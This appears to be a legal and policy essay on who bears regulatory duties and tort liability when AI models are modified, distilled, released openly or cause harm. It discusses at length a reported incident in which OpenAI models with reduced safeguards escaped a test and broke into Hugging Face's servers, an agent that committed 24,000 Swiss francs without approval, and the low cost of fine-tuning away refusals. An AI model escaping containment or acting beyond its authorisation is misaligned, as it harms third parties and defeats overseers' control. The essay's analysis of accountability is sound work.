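The one-third rule works worst for changes that take little training. The Allen Institute used 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to adjust Tülu. If B could remove the refusals from A's model with the same amount, it would use 1/24,000 of its EU threshold, and customers could get help with requests that A had trained the model to refuse.

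In principle, the European Commission can deal with this, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the test is whether the model's capabilities or risk changed significantly. But the Commission's summary for companies presents the figure almost as a fixed threshold, and B could reasonably rely on it.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose comparing how the two models behave. Their preferred method gives each model a score in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences. If A's model scores 5, 6, 4 and 7 and B's version scores 5, 6, 4.5 and 8, the distance between them is

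0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

A regulator would treat B's version as a new model if the distance exceeded some threshold. The proposal leaves the threshold's value open as a policy choice. With simple addition, several small changes in the same direction add up to the same distance as one large change, so a company could not avoid the threshold by modifying a model in stages, provided the regulator always compared the result with the original.

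The other method compares the models' answers question by question. A score of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would. This method can reveal a narrow change, such as better hacking, that hardly affects the broad scores, but only if the regulator includes questions about hacking.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the broad scores because general-purpose models are defined by their range of abilities. These scores make sense for deciding whether B has made a different general-purpose model, but they are less useful for safety. If B removes a model's refusals, the model's abilities may stay exactly the same, and the distance would then be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they leave measuring propensities for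 later work.

Testing behaviour is also slower than counting compute. They call it "moderately burdensome" and suggest that regulators run experiments on the most popular modification methods to find out which less burdensome measures predict a change in behaviour. Any such measure would have to account for whether a modification adds or removes a skill, because removing one is much easier.

Until that work exists, a better rule might keep the one-third test and add a short list of changes that always count, regardless of how much compute they use. The list could include deliberately removing safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks, since B knows when it is doing that.

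Regulating companies that modify models has limits because there are so many of them. Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that placing duties directly on these companies may be impractical and discourage innovation. They expect governments will need to make original developers reduce the risks of modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make.

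### Joint development and distillation

In the EU, a company that pays another to train a model and then puts it on the market under its own name is the model's provider. A website that only hosts the model for download is not a provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, and the Commission decides case by case. Partners would be wise to agree before training who will keep the records and answer the Commission's letters. SB 53's definitions do not mention joint training, so two companies that each contributed half of a 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run could both claim to be below the 10²⁶ threshold.

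B could also train its own "student" model on the outputs of A's model, a method called distillation. Suppose A's model generates two trillion tokens and B uses them to train a student with 100 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training on them takes 1.2 × 10²⁴, which totals 2.8 × 10²⁴. The Commission would not add the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that A used to train its own model.

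B's student is a new general-purpose model, so B has all the ordinary duties. It would have had none of them if it had spent the same 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP fine-tuning A's weights. But that compute is well below 10²⁵ FLOP, so B avoids the heavier duties unless the Commission designates the student, even if the student is nearly as capable as its teacher. Curl sees the same loophole in SB 53 and suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute. That would be hard to enforce when another company owns the teacher and may not know that anyone has copied it.

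### Open-weight models

The AI Act exempts providers of some open-source models from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, because publishing weights reveals little about either.

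To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, and must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A licence limited to research does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to buy a separate licence. Proportionate safety restrictions are allowed.

Kimi's licence is a borderline case. According to a user who quoted it on Cursor's forum, in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, it requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display Kimi's name prominently. The Commission accepts requirements to give credit but objects to restrictions triggered by the number of users. The clause requires only credit, so the Commission would probably accept it.

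The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so A would keep all its duties even if it gave its 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model away. SB 53 has no exemption for open weights either, because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy.

After publishing the weights, A can correct its documentation, warn known users, release a safer version and take down its own download page. It can sue a company that breaks the licence, if it can identify the company. Since none of this deletes the copies people already have, A has to do most of its work before release, including testing what happens when somebody tries to fine-tune the safeguards away.

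The FRONTIER Act classes releasing a model's weights, or letting customers fine-tune it for the first time, as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have gone further. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, it would have required developers to take steps against misuse of their models by others, whereas SB 53 imposes no such liability.

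### What A must tell B and C

A model's developer must give companies that build the model into AI systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties. The European Commission's list of what to provide covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its design and formats, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer must supply this without waiting for a request.

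Training compute is not on that list but in a separate set of documents, which A gives to the AI Office on request. B may therefore be unable to get the one figure that determines whether B is a provider. Adding the figure to the information A must give its customers would be a simple improvement, although A might object that it helps competitors.

C has a bigger problem because A's documents describe A's model, but C is using B's version. If B stayed below one-third and is not a model provider, it has no provider's duty to tell C what it changed. Suppose B's fine-tuning made the model more likely to invent refund policies. C would have to find this through its own tests or insist on a contract requiring B to disclose it.

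If A's model is open-source and exempt, A owes neither company this documentation. They have to work from what A has published.

### What contracts can shift

Contracts can fill many of these gaps. B can promise to describe its changes, C can require notice of incidents, and A can reserve the right to inspect how B uses the model. The companies can also agree on who does the testing and who pays if something goes wrong.

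A contract term can change which company is the provider. Suppose A supplies its model only outside the EU and clearly forbids anyone to use or distribute it in the EU, including as part of another company's product. If C builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission would treat C as the provider of the model. Without that term, A would be the provider, even if it had never sold anything in the EU.

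This protects A from responsibility for a market it tried to avoid, but it could leave C with duties it cannot perform. C would have to assess the systemic risks of a model it did not train, and A would have no EU duty to hand over the documents. C should get those documents by contract, along with A's permission to sell in Europe, or choose another model.

A private agreement generally does not bind the regulator. If company A pays company B to run safety tests and B fails to run them, A has still broken its duty and faces the fine. A may be able to recover the money from B. SB 53 also bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop the safety staff it protects from reporting a catastrophic danger.

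## Deciding who is liable when a model causes harm

Companies can agree by contract which of them pays for an accident, but the people they injure usually haven't signed one. In the case of the bank whose AI tool got into a hospital's network and locked its records, the hospital and its patient would have to rely on tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful injuries without a contract. In the United States, this law comes mostly from state judges, who have decided very few cases about AI.

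Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey explained the basic rules to developers and policymakers in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024). Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the first rulings since then. He is one of two reporters for the American Law Institute's project on the subject, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Judges often follow the institute's summaries of the law, so his views may carry extra weight.

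### What the hospital would have to prove

| Theory | What the hospital must prove | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and the failure caused a kind of harm that the law compensates | Showing what reasonable care required and that it would have prevented the harm |
| Product liability | A product was defective and the defect caused the harm | Courts may not treat a model as a product |
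| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity | The activity stays highly dangerous even with reasonable care, and that danger caused the harm | No settled rule puts AI development in this category |

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* explains strict liability with a neighbour's dog that gets through a fence and damages a car. The neighbour has to pay, however well built the fence was. In a negligence case, the quality of the fence could decide the outcome.

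Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. A company can be liable for a badly assembled product even if it was careful. For a flaw in the design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the company was careless. Others ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect.

Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only one of the three that clearly applies to AI developers today.

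### Foreseeability and criminal users

A negligent company is normally liable only for harm it could have foreseen. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that when someone gives an AI agent a vague instruction, neither the user nor the developer can predict the exact steps the agent will take. Some scholars answer that courts should ask only whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test may establish a duty of care, but says it does not help a court decide how to divide the blame.

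Foreseeability gets easier to prove after each incident. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by The Straits Times, said OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent if it faced a lawsuit over Hugging Face, but later defendants could not.

If a criminal uses the model to break into the hospital, the criminal is liable, but the hospital may never find them, and they probably could not pay. Courts sometimes also hold a company responsible if it should have guarded against that very crime, just as they might hold a landlord responsible for leaving a front door broken after a series of burglaries. They are reluctant to do this for ordinary sales. For example, a car dealer generally has no duty to check that customers have driving licences.

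A model can resemble either case. Ramakrishnan imagines one that teaches programming so well that a student learns to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing it. A developer that skipped its tests for hacking ability and sold the model to anonymous customers would be much more like the landlord. Some in the industry think the developer of a general model should never be liable for misuse, which Ramakrishnan calls indefensible. Courts have not yet decided where liability begins between these two cases.

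### Proving that carelessness caused the harm

Even if the model locked the hospital's records and its developer was careless, the hospital might lose its lawsuit, because it must also prove that the carelessness caused the harm. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the hospital must prove that the test would probably have revealed the flaw and led the developer to fix it or hold the model back.

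"Probably" means more likely than not. If experts estimate a 60% chance that the test would have prevented the accident, the hospital can recover its whole loss. If they estimate 40%, it ordinarily recovers nothing, even though skipping the test made the accident more likely.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wrote about the Hugging Face break-in, considers this a major reason to abandon negligence for frontier AI, because nobody can trace through a model's workings how a missing test led to a particular output. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the rule when it would defeat a whole category of deserving claims. If a company fails to warn of a danger, for instance, many courts presume the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 case about a drug overdose, a federal appeals court allowed causation to be inferred because the careless act had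 raised the risk of exactly the type of accident that occurred. The hospital with 40% odds might therefore get its case to a jury, but it could not count on that.

When a model's weights are open, the victim may be unable to show which model the attacker used. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs, but copies on other people's machines may leave none. Ramakrishnan notes that this lack of evidence perversely rewards a developer for choosing the riskier form of release. Under negligence law, at least, a jury could count that choice against the developer.

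Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction" rule to make carelessness easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a crime or a serious wrong if a person did it, or was plainly less safe than people could expect, a jury could infer that the developer had been careless without expert evidence about the model's training. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

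### The chatbot lawsuits

Most of the early evidence on how courts will apply these rules comes from lawsuits over suicides. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

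The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

OpenAI faces similar claims. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven suits filed on 6 November 2025, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative. In an earlier suit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager, OpenAI answered that the model had passed thorough testing. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that such behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. These defendants dispute whether they took reasonable care, a question that negligence law can handle.

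AI developers have not been able to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to Schonander and MacCarthy's *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (2026), it is generally acknowledged that the section does not cover generative AI companies, because their models help produce the content. A developer might still try to invoke it when a chatbot merely repeats something a user wrote. As Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out, Section 230 does not address software in general, so it would be little help to a company whose agent had broken into a computer.

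State governments can also sue under consumer protection law, which often does not require them to prove that a product caused a particular person's injury. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* says that Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

### What Hugging Face could claim

OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which had bought nothing from OpenAI. Hugging Face could base a negligence claim on OpenAI's decision to reduce the models' safeguards, which OpenAI described in a blog post. Weil doubts that the decision was unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew and the value of testing less restricted models. OpenAI had also tried to isolate the test and had trained its models not to behave this way. Weil's July article does not discuss the unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's engineers had noticed in May. A claim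 that OpenAI should have investigated that traffic properly looks stronger than a claim that it should not have run the test.

Hugging Face would then have to show that a proper investigation would have prevented the break-in, and that negligence law covers its loss. The intruders reached some internal datasets and login credentials, and the clean-up may have been expensive, but the attack injured nobody. US courts allow negligence claims for purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Hugging Face could argue that tampering with its servers damaged its property, but a court might disagree and dismiss the claim even if OpenAI had been clearly careless.

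Ramakrishnan calls such gaps a "remedial black hole". He would close them by giving developers a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. A court would have to extend this duty slightly to help Hugging Face, because the duty covers releasing agents and the models were in an internal test.

Product liability would probably fail for the same reason. It covers products that a company has put on the market, but OpenAI was running the models itself. One was unreleased, and OpenAI was using the other in a test that no customer had ordered. It would not matter that Hugging Face was never a customer, because a pedestrian can sue the maker of a defective car without having bought one.

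Strict liability would fit the incident better. Courts have generally refused to apply it to companies that only sell dangerous things, such as guns, but here OpenAI carried out the dangerous activity itself. Courts also tend to exclude common activities. Although writing emails with AI is common, very few organisations test the hacking ability of frontier models with their safeguards reduced. Hugging Face would still have to persuade a judge to recognise a new category of strict liability.

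Weil also considers vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly, but not if he leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's models were pursuing the high test score OpenAI had asked for, so their conduct was closer to the first case. But the law doesn't treat a model as an employee or as a person capable of committing a wrong.

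The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is similarly limited to people who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission. Calo thinks a criminal case would also be unlikely to succeed, since prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest group, sued OpenAI in September. Lotz reports that the suit relies on California's computer access and unfair competition laws, and alleges that people at OpenAI either knew of the intrusion or were wilfully blind to it. The group says the incident forced it to divert staff and resources. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access, so even a complete victory would not pay for Hugging Face's clean-up. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

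A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case.

### Strict liability or negligence

Weil argues for strict liability on the ground that frontier AI stays dangerous even when developers are careful. If OpenAI took every reasonable precaution and its models still escaped, a negligence rule would leave Hugging Face to bear the losses from an experiment that benefits OpenAI. Strict liability would make OpenAI pay, and would give it a reason to look for safety measures that no court would think to require. The victim also would not have to prove carelessness.

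Weil also argues that negligence law covers only how carefully a company did something, not whether it should have done it at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees. Courts have held that a drug can be too dangerous to sell with any warning, and a jury could similarly find that a developer should not have released a model whose behaviour it could not control. This seems right in principle, though few juries will have the evidence to second-guess a decision to train a model.

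Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would bear all the costs of a model but receive only some of its benefits. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about the safe dose of a common medicine. The answers save them $5 million worth of trouble, and the developer captures $200,000 of that value, but one person misuses the information and suffers $1 million of harm. Society is still better off by $4 million, but a strictly liable developer would lose $800,000, so it would train its model to refuse the question. Under a negligence rule, it could keep answering if that was reasonable.

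Weil and others would instead subsidize the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's calculation about this question, because the developer would receive it either way. A separate subsidy for each useful kind of answer would be impossible to administer.

Strict liability could be limited to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, but it is hard to say which abilities qualify. Finding flaws in software, for example, helps defenders as well as attackers. Ramakrishnan expects that a court deciding which abilities qualify would end up weighing risks against benefits, much as in negligence cases.

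Another objection concerns disasters too large for the developer to pay for. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer has $5 billion in assets, could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and can choose among three sets of precautions.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Average loss to society | Average loss to the developer if strictly liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
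| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive precautions, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic set, which costs it $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced set and $205 million for the comprehensive one. A negligence rule can lead to better precautions because a developer that takes reasonable care pays no damages. If courts regard the advanced precautions as reasonable care, the developer can avoid liability by spending $50 million on them, which is less than the basic set's $60 million total.

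Ramakrishnan says a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger sets of precautions, but his numbers support this only for the advanced set. If courts required the comprehensive set, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, while taking the basic precautions and risking bankruptcy would cost it only $60 million on average. For disasters on this scale, neither rule is enough without insurance or some other source of money.

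The best rule may depend on who was in control. Ramakrishnan's objections are strong when a customer misuses a generally useful model, and negligence seems better there. But if a model breaks into a stranger's computers during the developer's own test, there is no customer to blame, the developer chose the risk, and it can usually afford the clean-up. Strict liability in that narrower case would do little to discourage developers from letting models give useful answers about medicine. It might discourage some useful safety tests, but mostly those that a company could not afford to contain properly.

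### Dividing a $100 million loss

More than one company is often at fault. Suppose the hospital and its patients lose $100 million, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the model's original developer, 30% to the software firm that modified the model and 20% to the bank that used it. The software firm is insolvent and pays nothing.

Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full $100 million from any defendant, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the others. If the court divides the missing $30 million in proportion to fault, the developer's share rises to $71.4 million and the bank's to $28.6 million. Under proportional liability, each defendant owes only its own share, and the victims do not recover the missing $30 million.

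Many states combine joint and proportional liability. In most negligence cases, California applies joint liability to financial losses, such as medical bills, and proportional liability to pain and suffering. The table assumes $60 million in financial losses and $40 million for pain and suffering.

| Rule | Developer pays | Bank pays | Victims' uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $71.4 million | $28.6 million | None |
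| Proportional | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| California's mixture | $62.9 million | $25.1 million | $12 million |

Joint liability protects victims best, but it can be harsh on a company that was only slightly at fault. If the developer were the insolvent one, the bank would owe $40 million despite being only 20% at fault. Under proportional liability, however, a developer could let thinly funded firms do the risky modifications, knowing that it would never have to cover their share of the damages.

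The percentages matter under either rule, and juries will have little to guide them. Yao proposes that they use the log of the user's requests and the agent's actions to find the point where the agent left its authorised task. In one case, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Under Yao's approach, the key question is whether the man had ever approved a major payment as part of the plan. The method requires a complete log, and the company that kept it may be a defendant.

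The original developer of a model may not be liable for harm caused by someone else's careless changes to it. If a university carelessly fine-tunes a model for diagnosing rare diseases, Ramakrishnan would hold the developer liable only if it had reason to expect carelessness. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make the developer pay in some cases regardless of how careful it was. As Weil describes them, this would happen when an AI system does something that would be wrongful for a human, and neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended this or was careless.

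### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use online. American courts have left open whether software is a product. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification can bring one under the new directive.

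A claimant must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A claimant who could show only that a missing test might have prevented an accident would often do better under these rules than in the United States.

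The directive also makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that a third party, such as a hacker who exploited the defect, also contributed to the harm.

The directive has large gaps, though. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use exclusively for work. In the running example, the injured patient could sue, but the hospital could not recover its lost income. Hugging Face would have no claim, because it is a company and because OpenAI had not put the unreleased model on the market. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

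The most important defence for frontier developers may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might raise it when an ability or tendency emerged unexpectedly in training. Showing that the company's own staff missed the problem is not enough, but the defence could still bring back some of the argument about reasonable care that the directive is meant to avoid. Member states can exclude the defence in some circumstances.

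Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a state misses the deadline, claimants there generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring negligence claims under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) interprets both directives as recognising that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in obtaining evidence. Without the second directive, a business that suffers a loss like Hugging Face's has to rely on ordinary national law, which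 differs across 27 countries.

### American bills

No federal law sets special liability rules for AI developers. The main proposals differ in whom they would make liable and whether the victim would have to prove fault.

| Proposal | Status | Who would be liable | Fault required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senators announced it in October 2026 | Operators and developers of AI agents that hack | Yes |
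| CLAIM Act | House proposal | Operators and developers of AI agents that hack | Details not settled |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system | Not for every claim |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Developers | Based on product liability |

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, comes closest to covering the Hugging Face incident. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

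In a repeat of the incident, OpenAI would be both operator and developer. It could hardly deny knowing that its models might be able to hack, since it was testing for that ability. The bill would also remove the need to prove that a human intended the break-in. The dispute would then be over whether the safeguards were reasonable, so the victim would still need much of the evidence that makes a negligence case difficult today.

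According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is another bill that would let victims sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking. It may be the unnamed draft bill by a House Democrat, meant to make it easier to sue AI developers, that Grande (2026) reported on 7 October in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft is much broader. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) says it would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and would cover financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical injury. Claimants would not have to prove that a safer design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". Companies that contributed to the same harm would be jointly liable, and could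 not use contracts to waive victims' rights or limit liability unreasonably. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years.

The draft would remove one of the biggest obstacles for a victim like Hugging Face by including financial harm. But because the draft follows product liability so closely, a developer might still argue that an unreleased model in an internal test was not a product.

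### Protecting developers that follow the rules

Some proposals would limit lawsuits. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a panel whose participants named six possible tools for governing AI, including safe harbours, which protect companies that meet set conditions. A safe harbour gives developers certainty and a strong reason to comply.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits over errors that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals make when using AI, unless the developer was reckless or worse. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about its model, but the model would not have to meet any particular safety standard.

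As Shavell's model implies, even a liability shield tied to real safety standards can discourage precautions. For example, if a law fully protected any developer that ran five specified tests, a developer would have no financial reason to run a sixth that cost $2 million and prevented $20 million of expected harm. Ramakrishnan points out that judges can already dismiss negligence claims early if those claims threaten useful activities, which weakens the case for blanket immunity.

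A legislature could let a developer use compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which a victim could rebut by showing that the developer knew of a danger the rules did not cover. A developer that skipped a test the rules did not require could still lose in court if its own staff had warned that the test was needed. The legislature could also treat a breach of a safety rule as proof of carelessness, as many states already do with other safety laws.

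## Making sure that damages can be paid

Damages help a victim only if the defendant can pay them. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay "judgment-proof." Such a defendant also has too little reason to prevent accidents, as Shavell's model shows.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion lets a new model run its training systems with little supervision, and this practice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss to society is

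$10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion.

The developer can pay at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is only

$100 billion ÷ 10,000 = $10 million.

If spending $50 million on better supervision would remove the risk, the benefit to society would be 20 times the cost, but the developer would save money by doing nothing.

Some developers are now richer than the one in the example. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company is expected to be valued at more than $1 trillion. But even a company with $1 trillion to lose would face an expected liability of only $100 million, a tenth of the expected loss. Much of that value would probably vanish after a catastrophe. Victims might have to share the rest with other creditors, and Anthropic has promised to spend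 roughly $800 billion on computing.

### Claims against a bankrupt company

A defendant can run out of money long before damages reach the trillions. Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

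The bankruptcy filing generally halts private lawsuits against the company, so people with claims have to join its other creditors. State governments can keep trying to stop unlawful conduct, but National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* explains that they may be unable to collect any money they win. The claims also lowered the price of the business. The company's bankers approached 28 possible buyers before the filing, and the lawsuits and investigations were a major obstacle to a deal.

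A new company, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction for the platform with a bid worth about $32 million. Only $24.7 million of that is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney would pay another $20 million for a technology licence. A judge still has to approve both deals, and a hearing is due on 7 December.

The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. As an illustration, if $15 million of it went to lawyers, secured lenders and running costs, and valid claims came to $100 million, claimants would get about 30 cents on the dollar, and a family owed $5 million would receive roughly $1.5 million. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed, so delay leaves less money for everyone it owes.

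The buyer would normally take the business free of most old claims, and the chatbots could keep earning money for their new owner. The families who settled in January were in a better position because Google was also a party to their settlements.

### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

Nobody can sue over a catastrophe before it happens, and the developer could not pay the damages after it happens. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes that courts charge developers for this risk in cases over lesser accidents, by awarding punitive damages on top of ordinary compensation.

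In the example, the developer's expected liability is $990 million too low. Suppose the same lack of supervision also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that the developer can pay for, such as a model locking a hospital's records. The extra award would be

$990 million ÷ 0.1 = $9.9 billion.

The developer has a 1 in 10 chance of paying this, which adds $990 million to the expected cost of the practice. The $50 million for better supervision is then well worth spending.

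Weil would allow such awards only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the lesser accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. The hospital case might qualify, because better supervision could also stop a more dangerous escape, but a chatbot's false statement about a local business probably would not. He acknowledges that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large one, for example by blocking access only to hospitals. To limit this, he would make the size of the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked.

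A court would have to estimate both probabilities, and modest disagreements between experts would change the award enormously.

| Chance of catastrophe | Chance of lesser accident | Extra award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | $990 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | $9.9 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | $99 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | $99 billion |

An award of $99 billion would take almost everything the developer owns. If the lesser accident were rarer than about 1 in 100, the developer could not pay the punitive damages either. The method therefore works only if warning accidents are fairly common, and some catastrophes may not have any.

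The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the hospital lost $100 million, the extra $9.9 billion would be 99 times its loss. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. A court might treat Weil's award differently because it is for endangering people, but a legislature could not override the constitutional limits. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that current law greatly restricts punitive damages and calls his proposals "much more controversial" than his account of the law.

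### What insurers cover now

Insurance can pay for damages that a developer cannot, provided that insurers are willing to sell it. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic told investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to insure itself.

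Businesses that use AI are better covered, though they may lose some of that cover when they renew their policies. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) points out that many ordinary policies still cover AI losses, such as those from discrimination by a hiring tool. But in January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from general liability policies. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI (National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*).

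By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states but had put few AI exclusions into use, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some policies sold specifically for AI cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out any frontier model.

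Insurers worry most about many customers claiming at once. AI Central's *The coverage gap* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims in the same week, and premiums from unaffected customers would not cover them.

### When insurance makes accidents less likely

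Insurance can also make a developer less careful because the insurer will pay for accidents, a problem called moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by inspecting the developer, charging more for dangerous practices or refusing cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, 2025) examines when those efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

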